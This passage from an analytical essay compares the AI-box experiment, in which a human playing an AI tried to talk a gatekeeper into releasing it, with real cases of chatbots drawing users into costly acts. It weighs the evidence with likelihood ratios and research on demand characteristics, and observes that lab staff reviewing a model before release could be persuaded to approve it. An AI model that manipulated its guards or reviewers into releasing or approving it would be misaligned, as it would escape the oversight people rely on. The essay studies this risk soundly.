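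One of Datawitch's readers suggested a compromise in which both players let someone they trust read the log and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether the AI party had offered a bribe and whether the gatekeeper had given in to help the cause. This could still be done if the logs of Yudkowsky's games survive. If the answers cut the chance of another explanation from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2 to 136, and the conversations would stay private.

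### Participants who sense what a study hopes for

Even a sincere gatekeeper may have responded to the situation as well as to the argument. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how acquaintances who were asked for a favour and then told to do five push-ups asked "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" when they were given the same instruction.

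Orne's group then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. They gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and left the room. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. Other participants found a card after every sheet telling them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one, and they also carried on for hours. Afterwards they said it must have been a test of endurance. The trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, but they persuaded Orne that participants want a study to succeed and behave in whatever way they think will confirm its hypothesis. He called the cues they use to guess the hypothesis the study's "demand characteristics".

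A gatekeeper in the wager knows that the AI party is trying to prove him wrong, which may have helped him to resist. Orne suspected that cues work best when they are not too obvious, since people who know exactly what a researcher expects tend to lean the other way to be honest. The gatekeeper's stated job is also to refuse. But the demand characteristics of the wager could have pushed him in either direction, depending on whether he thought a good player held out or entered into the story.

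Recent work gives less reason to worry about such cues, at least online. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people divided a dollar with a stranger, and some were told that the researchers expected them to give more than usual. Of the people told this, 57 percent came to believe that the study was about giving a large share, compared with 14 percent of those told nothing. The people told this gave 35 cents on average and the others gave 32, a difference that could easily be chance. The other two experiments, on a moral dilemma and on attitudes to a group, found no clear effect either.

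Participants in the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues rated a proposal, talked about it and then rated it again. Orne had warned that anyone who takes the same test twice, with something in between, knows that the researcher expects a change. That knowledge seems unlikely to explain much of the trials' effect. The AIs moved people by 12.9 points, whereas when Woodley and colleagues told people what change to expect on a 100-point scale, the average moved by 0.1 points in the opposite direction.

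It is less reassuring about the wager, because the people who divided the dollar were strangers to the researchers and owed them nothing, whereas a gatekeeper spent hours in private with someone from his own community. Woodley and colleagues also describe an earlier study that used a blunter message, telling people that they would do the researchers a favour by acting in a certain way. It shifted behaviour in every game, though a later study that used the same message in other tasks found small and inconsistent effects. That message is the closer comparison if an AI party ever appealed to friendship or to the good of the cause.

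Asking the gatekeeper afterwards may not help much. Orne argued that after an experiment, neither side is keen to discover that the participant saw through it, because they would then have to throw out his results. He called this a "pact of ignorance". The two players in a wager have a similar interest in not finding out. The winner wants to have persuaded someone, and the loser would probably rather have met a brilliant argument than admit that he went along with a game.

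Transcripts would not settle everything either. When Orne told people who could not be hypnotized to pretend that they had been, they fooled even well-trained hypnotists. Researchers could run a similar test with the wager by asking some gatekeepers to fake being persuaded, then giving judges their logs mixed with those of other gatekeepers. If the judges could not tell who was pretending, a convincing transcript would be poor evidence that the gatekeeper had been persuaded. The logs would still expose bribes and deals, but not a mere lack of interest.

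### In defence of the games

Selective reporting is one explanation that we can largely set aside. If Yudkowsky could persuade only 1 percent of gatekeepers, he would have needed about 300 games to collect three wins, and nearly 300 victorious opponents would have had to keep quiet about beating him. He also reported both of his defeats, which nobody would otherwise have been likely to hear about. One onlooker later recalled learning of the games before they took place and predicting confidently that nobody would let the AI out. (This defence doesn't extend to games by other players, since we don't know how many pairs tried it and never wrote it up.)

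The two defeats also count against fraud, since a man who could fake wins would surely have done so when thousands of dollars depended on it. But they don't count against indifference among the gatekeepers, which would lead to wins at low stakes and defeats at high ones.

A better defence is that hardly anyone expected these other reasons to matter until Yudkowsky had won. Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, wrote that he would never have believed two hours of conversation could change the minds of seemingly committed people. *Shut up and do the impossible!* collects baffled reactions from an internet forum. One person said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Another thought that either the games were fake or Yudkowsky was some kind of evil genius.

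These people thought beforehand that ten dollars and a little stubbornness would be enough to keep the AI in. None of them said that one gatekeeper in five would let it out from boredom or goodwill. A sceptic who adopts that figure after seeing the results is explaining them away with a weakness he had not believed in. The second gatekeeper, David McFadzean, knew that the first had lost, but he said that this proved nothing and that he was still convinced no words could make him release the AI. He almost certainly realized that losing would embarrass him.

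I don't think this justifies the ratio of 826, because people often fail to foresee ordinary motives, and boredom is still far more common than a one-in-100,000 coincidence.

 It does make 1 in 20 a fair alternative to 1 in 5, which would put the ratio at about 12.

In the experiment, a human also played the AI. If a person can sometimes persuade a committed gatekeeper to release the AI, a more persuasive machine should succeed at least as often, and today's AIs already out-persuade elite debaters on political questions. A win through persuasion therefore sets a minimum for what a capable AI could do, but a win because the gatekeeper got bored does not, since his boredom didn't depend on how persuasive his opponent was.

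### What the episodes have that the games lack

The chatbot episodes avoid several of these problems. Lemoine lost his job at Google, so he probably wasn't just playing along, as someone might to make a game more interesting. The systems were real AIs, so we don't have to infer what a machine might do from what a human player did. Researchers have also read the logs of 19 harmed users, and Lemoine published an edited version of his interview.

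In that interview, Lemoine suggested to LaMDA that it wanted to be recognized as sentient before asking whether it did. In Orne's terms, Lemoine supplied the demand characteristics, and a model trained to continue conversations plausibly makes an excellent "good subject". Readers can see the leading question in the log and discount the answer, but they can't check Yudkowsky's games this way because those logs are private.

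The episodes have other explanations too, since a user may have been lonely, ill or looking for a cause before he used the chatbot. But one genuine case is enough to support the possibility claim, and more cases make it likelier that at least one is genuine. Suppose each reported case has a 90 percent chance of some explanation other than the chatbot's text, and that the same standard applies to Yudkowsky's three wins. The chance that none is genuine is then 0.9³, or 73 percent, for the three wins, and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, for 100 independent chatbot cases. Even if the cases Adele Lopez collected amount to only 20 independent ones, the chance that none is genuine is 12 percent.

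The same numbers do nothing for the gatekeeper claim, since none of these users was a guard.

### The missing parts, claim by claim

The table lists the four parts of the wager that the episodes lack and shows how each absence affects the strength of an episode as evidence for each claim.

| What the episodes lack | Possibility claim | Frequency claim | Steering claim | Gatekeeper claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
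| A commitment to refuse | **Unchanged:** the claim covers people who never meant to resist | **Strengthens:** ordinary users rarely start out determined to refuse | **Weakens:** a willing user may have been heading for the act anyway | **Weakens:** nobody tested the resolve that the claim is about |
| An AI known to aim at release | **Unchanged:** the act benefits the AI whatever produced the words | **Unchanged:** a count of cases is the same with or without an aim | **Weakens:** without a target, nobody can show that the AI hit one | **Weakens:** a chatbot that only agrees would praise a guard for refusing |
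| A single act of release | **Strengthens:** repeated, costly acts are harder to dismiss as a whim | **Weakens:** researchers can't count an act that nobody has defined | **Weakens:** an observer can choose the target after seeing the result | **Weakens:** a user can do many small favours without opening anything |
| A small, known number of trials | **Unchanged:** one sound case is enough, however many failures there were | **Weakens:** reports without a total give no share | **Weakens:** among millions of users, some will do almost anything by coincidence | **Weakens:** the most susceptible of millions may be nothing like a chosen guard |

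The cell for the AI's aim and the gatekeeper claim is the most open to dispute. Some readers would mark it "strengthens" because they think a chatbot that wins people over without trying could also steer them if it tried. The mark should change if researchers showed that a model trained to please becomes good at steering people as soon as someone gives it a goal.

### The case for each side

People who think the real cases are stronger evidence can point out that the AI-box experiment is role-play between two people, with ten dollars of someone else's money at stake, and that only the players know what they said. In the real cases, people talked to actual chatbots and could have closed the window at any time. Some gave up jobs, money or months of their lives, although the chatbots had no known plan and were much cruder than the systems people now fear. Anyone who wants to rely on human guards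 should find this more worrying than the experiment.

The case that the episodes are the weaker evidence can start with the number of users. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will fall in love with almost anything and write letters on its behalf. Users who found the chatbot tiresome left, and it mostly encouraged the rest in directions they were already taking. None of them had sworn to refuse a particular request and then granted it, as somebody did in the wagers. The wagers are therefore the only evidence, however poor, about the question people were arguing over in 2002.

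Much of this disagreement is about which claim is at issue. The first argument is a good one for the possibility claim and the second is a good one about the gatekeeper claim, so a person could accept both. Asking each side what would change its mind would help show which claim it has in mind. Someone who would give way on learning that only one user in ten million had ever acted for a chatbot is thinking about the frequency claim, while someone who would not care about that number but would care a great deal about one persuaded guard is thinking about the gatekeeper claim. Both sides should prefer the charity experiment as evidence on the steering claim, because it gave an AI a target and compared the results with a control group.

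Some of the disagreement is about facts, though, and would remain even if everyone said which claim they meant. The two sides disagree about how often a wager ends in release for reasons other than persuasion. If one person puts that rate at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 5, the weights they give Yudkowsky's wins will differ by a factor of nearly 70, even if they agree about everything else. The two sides also disagree about how much a commitment adds to resistance. If it adds almost nothing, persuaded users are a fair sample of persuadable guards, and the episodes become the better evidence for the gatekeeper claim too.

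They may also disagree about whether future AIs will face any guards, since companies already connect many of their systems to the internet. If there are no guards, an AI will mostly have to persuade users, so the real cases resemble that future more closely than the AI-box experiment does.

One of Datawitch's readers argued that gatekeepers still exist. Before a laboratory releases a model, staff read some of what it writes and decide whether it is safe. The reader thought many of them overestimate their resistance to being fooled. Like a guard, these employees have a duty and know something about the danger. But most of them expect to approve the model, so they haven't resolved to refuse, and persuading them may be easier than winning the wager.

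### Adding the two together

Since the games and the episodes have different weaknesses, together they can sometimes support a conclusion that neither supports well alone. Suppose someone is considering three views of what text from an AI can do: it hardly ever persuades anybody, it persuades some users but only 1 in 100 committed guards, or it persuades some users and 1 in 10 committed guards. The table starts from invented probabilities for these views, treats the episodes as ruling out the first, and gives the wagers a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the third.

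| Evidence considered | Hardly anybody | Users, and 1 guard in 100 | Users, and 1 guard in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Episodes only | About 0% | 83% | 17% |
| Wagers only | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Both | About 0% | 71% | 29% |

The episodes raise the probability that one guard in ten would give in from 10 to 17 percent, but only because they rule out the view that nobody gives in. The odds between the other two views stay at 5 to 1. The wagers provide little evidence about users, but they shift those odds to 5 to 2.

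How much the episodes add therefore depends on what a person already believed. Anyone who knew that swindlers use letters and email to persuade people to send money had little reason to think that text hardly ever persuades anyone. That person would start with almost nothing in the first column, and the episodes would barely change the last column.

Multiplying the two effects is valid only if the games and the episodes don't share a flaw, and to some extent they do. Both involve people with an unusual interest in AI, and both became public because someone found the outcome striking. The engineer who fell for Charlotte already knew about the AI-box experiment and described his own experience in its terms, so his story is not fully independent evidence. If the same kind of person is easy to persuade in both settings, the two together are weaker evidence about a carefully chosen guard than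 the table implies.

The gatekeepers in the games had resolved to refuse but faced no real danger, while the people in the episodes faced real consequences but had made no such resolution. Even together, the games and the episodes don't show how hard it would be to persuade a guard who has both the resolve and the danger. Such a guard might be much harder to persuade than either group, because the danger would give him a reason to keep his resolve.
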